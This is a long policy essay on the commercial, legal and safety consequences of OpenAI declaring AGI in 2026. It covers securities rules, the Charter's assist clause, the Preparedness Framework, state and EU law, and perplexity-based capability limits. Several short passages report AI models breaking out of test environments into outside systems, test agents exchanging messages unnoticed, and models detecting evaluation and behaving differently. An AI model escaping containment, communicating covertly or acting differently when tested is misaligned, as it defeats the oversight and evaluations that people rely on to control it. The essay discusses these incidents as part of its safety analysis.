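An IPO would increase OpenAI's legal risk when it makes claims about AGI. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive, whereas a claim under Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent or recklessness. OpenAI's mission is about AGI, so the company can hardly avoid the term in its registration statement, and its lawyers will probably want a heavily qualified definition.

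The law also limits publicity that might stir up demand before an offering. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google responded by adding the text to its prospectus. OpenAI's remarks at Astra's launch are unlikely to cause this problem because the sale is still months away, but a declaration a few weeks before the IPO might.

Staying silent about an internal AGI could also break the law. A company doesn't have to announce everything important it knows, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence doesn't make a statement misleading under Rule 10b-5. But a company can break the law by buying its own shares while hiding good news. In 2011 the SEC charged Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin products, with buying back employees' shares for too little while concealing that outside investors valued the company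 much more highly. If OpenAI bought shares from former employees without telling them about a system it considered AGI, those employees could make a similar complaint.

### Prices, customers and valuation after 3 September

There is little sign that Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" changed what customers would pay. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models on 30 July, five weeks before the launch, to give business customers more performance per dollar, in what looks like ordinary price competition. At the end of November, Fortune summarised a report that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating. Astra might have won customers OpenAI would otherwise have lost, but there was no visible surge.

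The evidence on valuation is more mixed. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, including their new investment. EconoTimes reports that in September OpenAI proposed raising $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, 64 percent above the March valuation. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it expected.

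Even the lower figure is 47 percent above March's, but both are targets, and OpenAI had not completed the sale. Investors may also have been reacting to Astra's abilities, the safety incidents, competition from Anthropic or unsettled markets, as Ma notes that war in Iran had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so there is no public share price for the day Brockman spoke. At most, the episode suggests that talk of AGI wasn't enough to get OpenAI the price it wanted.

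### Fundraising or real progress?

The order of events has made some people suspicious. The newsletter techtrenches.dev counts 129 days between the amended Microsoft contract and Brockman's slogan, with the draft IPO filing in between. It adds that OpenAI had reportedly declared an internal "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat it on benchmarks. It concedes that these dates are "a sequence, not a motive".

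OpenAI had a clear commercial motive to claim AGI. It was about to ask investors for $30 billion, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Claiming AGI would let OpenAI tell investors that it was still ahead in the contest that matters most, even with lower revenue.

The other explanation is that Brockman said it because he believed it and no longer had to worry about the contract. Astra was a large advance on some tests, and OpenAI was already training the more capable model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem days later. Brockman mentioned at the launch that the contractual trigger no longer existed. Altman also ruled out a quick IPO the following week, which would be odd if the aim was to prepare for one.

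The contract doesn't seem to have done much to stop OpenAI's leaders from talking about AGI, though. Altman's remark to Forbes and Brockman's figure of 70 to 80 percent both came while the clause was still in force, and Altman cited missing breakthroughs, not the contract, when he took his remark back. The end of the clause may still have made it easier for Brockman to say "we're there".

The delayed IPO is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than it looks, because the company was trying to raise money that same month from private investors, who could also be influenced by the news.

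Progress and commercial interest probably each partly explain Brockman's claim. Without a much better model, the claim would have attracted more ridicule than investment, so progress helps explain why he made it in September. Commercial interest better explains why he gave no definition or test, because a company that mainly wanted to report progress could have published its results on paid work alongside the claim, even if they were disappointing.

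### Commercial reasons not to declare AGI

OpenAI also has business reasons to avoid a formal declaration. Announcing AGI would have its full effect only once. If OpenAI declares that an internal system is AGI and the product that follows seems only a little better than Astra, investors may discount its next announcement. Waiting until customers can try the system would reduce that risk, although Anthropic or Google might make the claim first.

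A declaration could also make OpenAI's ordinary business harder to explain. Investors might ask why a company with AGI was still losing billions of dollars a quarter, or why it needed thousands of employees. OpenAI could answer that running the system is expensive and that other companies adopt new technology slowly. Both are plausible, but they would give investors a reason to pay less for the shares.

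For fundraising, a private demonstration may work better than a declaration. OpenAI can show an internal system to a few large investors under a confidentiality agreement and let them ask about its costs and failures, without making a public claim. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's antifraud rule, would still apply to what it told them. But people buying shares in the IPO would not get that demonstration and would have to rely mainly on the registration statement. If OpenAI believes by then that it has AGI, it will have to decide whether to say so in the registration statement, knowing that investors can sue over what it says there.

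## What a declaration could change in safety rules, company control and law

Apart from its contracts, OpenAI has made one well-known promise that depends on how close someone is to AGI. Its Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI itself, it wouldn't owe anyone help, and the promise might lapse.

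### What a rival would have to do

OpenAI made the promise because it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and its only example of a trigger is the better-than-even chance of success within two years.

More than one developer can have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Suppose OpenAI's chance is 80 percent and a rival's is 60 percent. The promise seems to apply, because the rival is close and OpenAI hasn't built AGI yet. OpenAI could reply that it came close first, and that "before we do" covers only a rival that is ahead. The wording allows both readings, but the fear of a race supports the broader one, because competitors have the least time for precautions when they are level.

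On either reading, a correct declaration would release OpenAI from the promise, because nobody else could then reach AGI first. The danger would remain, since a rival trying to catch up might take more risks.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. In April, Brockman thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. By the summer, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and its Fable 5 had the best score on the Remote Labor Index. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI's chance of success was well above half while Anthropic's was below half. This argument doesn't require Anthropic's chief executive to claim AGI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, but he was arguing for slower progress, not announcing that Anthropic was about to succeed.

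Whether Anthropic is safety-conscious enough is more debatable. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. But Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems after the company accidentally tested them outside a closed environment. OpenAI would judge this too, and it has an obvious reason not to conclude, just before selling shares to the public, that its main competitor is both careful and close to AGI.

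The promise might also be difficult to keep. Anthropic would have to want the help, and an agreement between two large competitors to stop competing is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI could stop on its own, but it would need such an agreement to assist a rival.

### Whether the promise is still in force

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, citing a statement of principles OpenAI had just published. That statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five includes the earlier promise to step aside. The closest passage says OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could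 collaborate in this way without stepping aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guide its work.

However, Altman didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found in September that the Charter was still on the company's website with the promise in it. OpenAI also had to agree to keep publishing the Charter when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in 2025. The campaign interprets the agreements as requiring OpenAI to carry out its mission using the Charter's principles. The promise therefore still seems to be in force, although OpenAI has hardly mentioned it lately and has published no plan for keeping it.

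*Built for broad benefit*, which Altman and Pachocki published on 8 June, makes the promise look even more out of place. It sets three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". It repeats the mission but doesn't define AGI or mention the Charter. Under the Charter, one developer would give way to another in a race. Altman and Pachocki instead want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them all down when necessary.

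The two remedies are compatible, but they reflect different worries. OpenAI's leaders now argue that a safe future is one in which many people and companies hold power. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have alone. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped the leading project, that project would gain even more power. OpenAI could reasonably have changed its mind since 2018 about which danger is greater, but it hasn't explained how the old promise fits with the new view.

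In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said this clause and the cap on investors' returns kept its incentives in line with safety. The cap ended in October 2025.

### Who can halt a model

The OpenAI Foundation's board has the broadest power, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, chairs the committee. He testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

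These powers come partly from commitments OpenAI made to the two attorneys general. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Delaware's are in a statement that it didn't object to the restructuring. The most important commitment is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore what a decision would cost shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, those issues include everything the committee's members decide.

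If keeping the promise to assist a rival counts as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the lost profits. Outsiders can't be sure it counts, because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what "safety and security" covers.

The attorneys general also have some power. They meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or hand over control. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Delaware will get advance notice of significant governance changes.

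AGI appears in these arrangements only because it is in OpenAI's mission and the Charter. Not For Private Gain lists no commitment that begins, ends or changes when OpenAI declares AGI. The board once had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but its current powers don't depend on whether OpenAI has done so. A declaration might still affect how people use their powers under these arrangements. For example, an attorney general who heard that OpenAI had AGI could ask for a meeting and send in experts, and would be under public pressure to do so.

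The committee might not know enough about an internal system to act. It oversees "model development and deployment", so its role isn't limited to products. But the delays Kolter described were to releases, which the committee gives a final review. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages as early as May, but didn't understand what it meant.

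Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. OpenAI had also agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. About a month before the late October 2026 deadline, Kolter was still the only such director. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a public share sale. It openly criticizes the restructuring, but it also reports where OpenAI has complied, and the shortage of independent directors is a matter of record.

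### The Preparedness Framework and Astra

Inside OpenAI, safeguards depend on the company's Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, defined levels of ability that trigger set safeguards. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it further until it has specified those safeguards.

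Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, a model reaches this threshold when it can find and build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems without human help. These exploits attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in August as Astra approached this level, then added encryption for the model's weights, more monitoring and tighter limits on network access. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both the version for business users in a programme called Daybreak and the version for ChatGPT subscribers.

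The rating therefore delayed OpenAI and restricted what it could sell. In the same week, Brockman said of the same model that the company had reached AGI, but his remark had no such effect.

The framework didn't work as OpenAI had designed it, though. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and planned to write the Critical safeguards before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company had to improvise them for Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. Even a clear threshold for when a company must act can leave the company to decide, under commercial pressure, what to do.

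The thresholds most relevant to an internal AGI are those for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as evidence either an agent that does a research scientist's work at a superhuman level or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, a gain as large as the one from the o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

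These thresholds mostly don't depend on whether a system can do most economically valuable work. The hypothetical research agent that double-books meetings would fail the Charter definition but could reach Critical, and OpenAI would then have to stop development and specify safeguards. The AI office worker, which does most desk jobs but never has an original idea, might meet the Charter definition (if physical work doesn't count) without reaching even High for self-improvement. Declaring the office worker AGI would not trigger any safeguards under the framework. OpenAI might still need some, because such a system could cause serious harm that isn't biological, chemical or digital, such as sudden job losses.

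OpenAI's rules for moving a model from research to staff use also apply whatever the company calls the model. But OpenAI wrote these rules and the framework, and can change both.

### What brings legal duties into force

Nothing in the main American and European legal schemes seems to depend on whether OpenAI calls a system AGI. A law could impose duties based on that name, or based on the system's abilities, the amount of computing power used to train it, or its release.

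| Scheme | What brings duties into force | Does it cover an unreleased system? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Computing power, plus the developer's revenue for the main duties | Yes, including internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Probably much the same |
| EU AI Act | Computing power or designation by the Commission, and then release | Mostly no |
| US review before release | Classified capability tests and a planned release, if the developer agrees | No, unless the developer offers it |
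| White House Accord | A company's signature and fixed dates | Through company-wide controls |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant law to an internal AGI. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Roughly every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

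OpenAI already has these obligations to California, whether or not it declares AGI. A declaration could matter indirectly, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Saying "We have AGI" probably wouldn't violate that rule, but adding "and it can't escape our control" might, if OpenAI's own tests suggested otherwise.

The law's main weakness is that each developer writes the framework it must follow. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it omits the rule about stopping development at the Critical level. OpenAI can be penalized for violating it, whereas the Preparedness Framework is largely a promise. The maximum penalty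 is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's current revenue.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after Altman's forecast period ends, and would change OpenAI's duties whether or not the company had declared AGI.

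In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that this threshold measures computing power rather than capability. The act's accompanying code of practice calls for risk tiers based on capability, but each company sets its own. Most of the duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so most would not apply to a model that OpenAI used only for its own research. They could apply if OpenAI relied on the model to provide a service to European customers, because the act's exception for internal use covers only processes that aren't essential to such a service.

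The American federal government has no compulsory test. Brockman said the officials who reviewed Astra had asked for no changes, but they had no power to require any. A 2023 order would have been more useful for an internal system because it required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computing power, whether or not they planned to release them. The government revoked it in 2025. Bello notes that China moved in a similar direction when its final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems that an earlier draft had covered.

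The newest American scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Those dates apply whether or not OpenAI has AGI by then. An auditor might look at how the company handles an internal system, but the commitments Reuters described don't require anyone to decide whether that system is AGI.

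Under an executive order from the same day, a system can legally be called superintelligent without being unusually capable. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything "artificial intelligence" already covered, so the term now applies to spam filters too. Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the term can no longer be used to identify when a more capable system needs closer checks.

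No American statute appears to define AGI in order to impose duties on developers. Congress used the term in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to plan for future AI, including systems that could lead to AGI. That provision requires nothing of a company that says it has built AGI.

### Should a declaration bring duties into force?

Legislators could still write such a law. It might require a company that declares AGI to notify the government, give independent testers access and delay any release for six months. The main attraction is that these duties would begin at a clear public moment. Most people have heard of AGI, but hardly anyone follows ratings for AI self-improvement. A government that needed public support for drastic measures might therefore get it more easily after an announcement. It also wouldn't have to prove that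 the system was AGI, because the company would have said so.

A law of this kind might also cover dangers that nobody had listed. Specific thresholds cover only anticipated abilities, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. A system that outperformed people at most work could disrupt an economy or concentrate power without reaching any of those thresholds.

But if declaring AGI triggered duties, a company could avoid them by not using the term. OpenAI has already reportedly held back its paper on levels of AI, partly because of the Microsoft contract. Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September, when the phrase had no consequences for him. He might well have chosen a different term if using it had meant a six-month delay.

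The companies that declared AGI would probably be the more candid ones, or those with the most to gain from publicity, and neither group is necessarily the most dangerous. The law would also apply too late to an internal system if the company used the system for months before announcing it.

An independent body could fix this by deciding whether a system is AGI, regardless of what its owner calls it. In roughly the same way, the World Health Organization, rather than the country where a disease breaks out, decides whether to declare an international health emergency. But an AGI body would need a definition with a threshold precise enough to hold up in court, and the law would then depend on that threshold rather than on the term "AGI".

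Thresholds for specific abilities avoid disputes over what counts as AGI, because a company has to test for an ability whatever it calls the system. Testers can also check one ability at a time, and lawmakers can match each duty to a specific danger. For example, a model that can attack computer networks needs strong security but perhaps no extra protection against misuse in biology.

Thresholds also have problems, and Bello's examples are fairly damaging. Anthropic first set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and use them. In April 2026, it acknowledged that a new model already met this wording on a very literal reading, but said the model didn't pose the level of risk it had meant. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a company that can rewrite a threshold after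 a model has met it isn't much more constrained than one that can avoid calling its model AGI.

Measurement is also less reliable than the argument for thresholds suggests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University concluded that models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves without human help, a capability that many people treat as a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that they hadn't crossed it. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. OpenAI calls its results for Astra "a lower bound".

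These problems are easier to fix than the problem with the term "AGI". If a legislature or an independent body set the thresholds, a company couldn't rewrite them, and it would have to explain a disputed result with evidence. If duties depended on a declaration, a company could avoid them by not making one, and nobody would have a claim to dispute. Duties should therefore depend on specific abilities, and the tests should cover internal systems before staff use them widely. A declaration could still give regulators a useful reason to ask questions, as long as they were free to ask without one.

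Governments may be moving slowly towards common thresholds. The leaders or representatives of 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They haven't agreed on the thresholds, and Bello observes that states also need a way to learn when an unreleased model has crossed one.

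### The November proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's leaders now support thresholds too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles behind the proposal. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

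They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, following an article by Pachocki a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

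perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below. The companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens.

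Perplexity has advantages over the measures in existing laws. A company can calculate it before turning a raw model into a product. It also reflects better methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who thought it a better basis than computing power for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

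Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but perplexity doesn't measure that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

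The most serious problem with using loss is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and ignores the large improvements that later come from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

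Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as good. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

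His criticism is persuasive against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's additions would fill much of the gap: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. OpenAI already tries to measure something close to the last of these for its self-improvement threshold.

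The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing do not include the share of economically valuable work at which a system outperforms people. A company could meet the Charter definition by giving an existing model better tools and more reinforcement learning, without changing its perplexity. It could also reach an agreed limit with a raw model that had never been used for work.

Anthropic has gone further on one point. Landymore reports that it will now wait 14 days after developing a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The wait is short and the rule is voluntary. But if OpenAI adopted the same rule, it would apply to an internal system before customers saw the system, whether or not Altman called it AGI.
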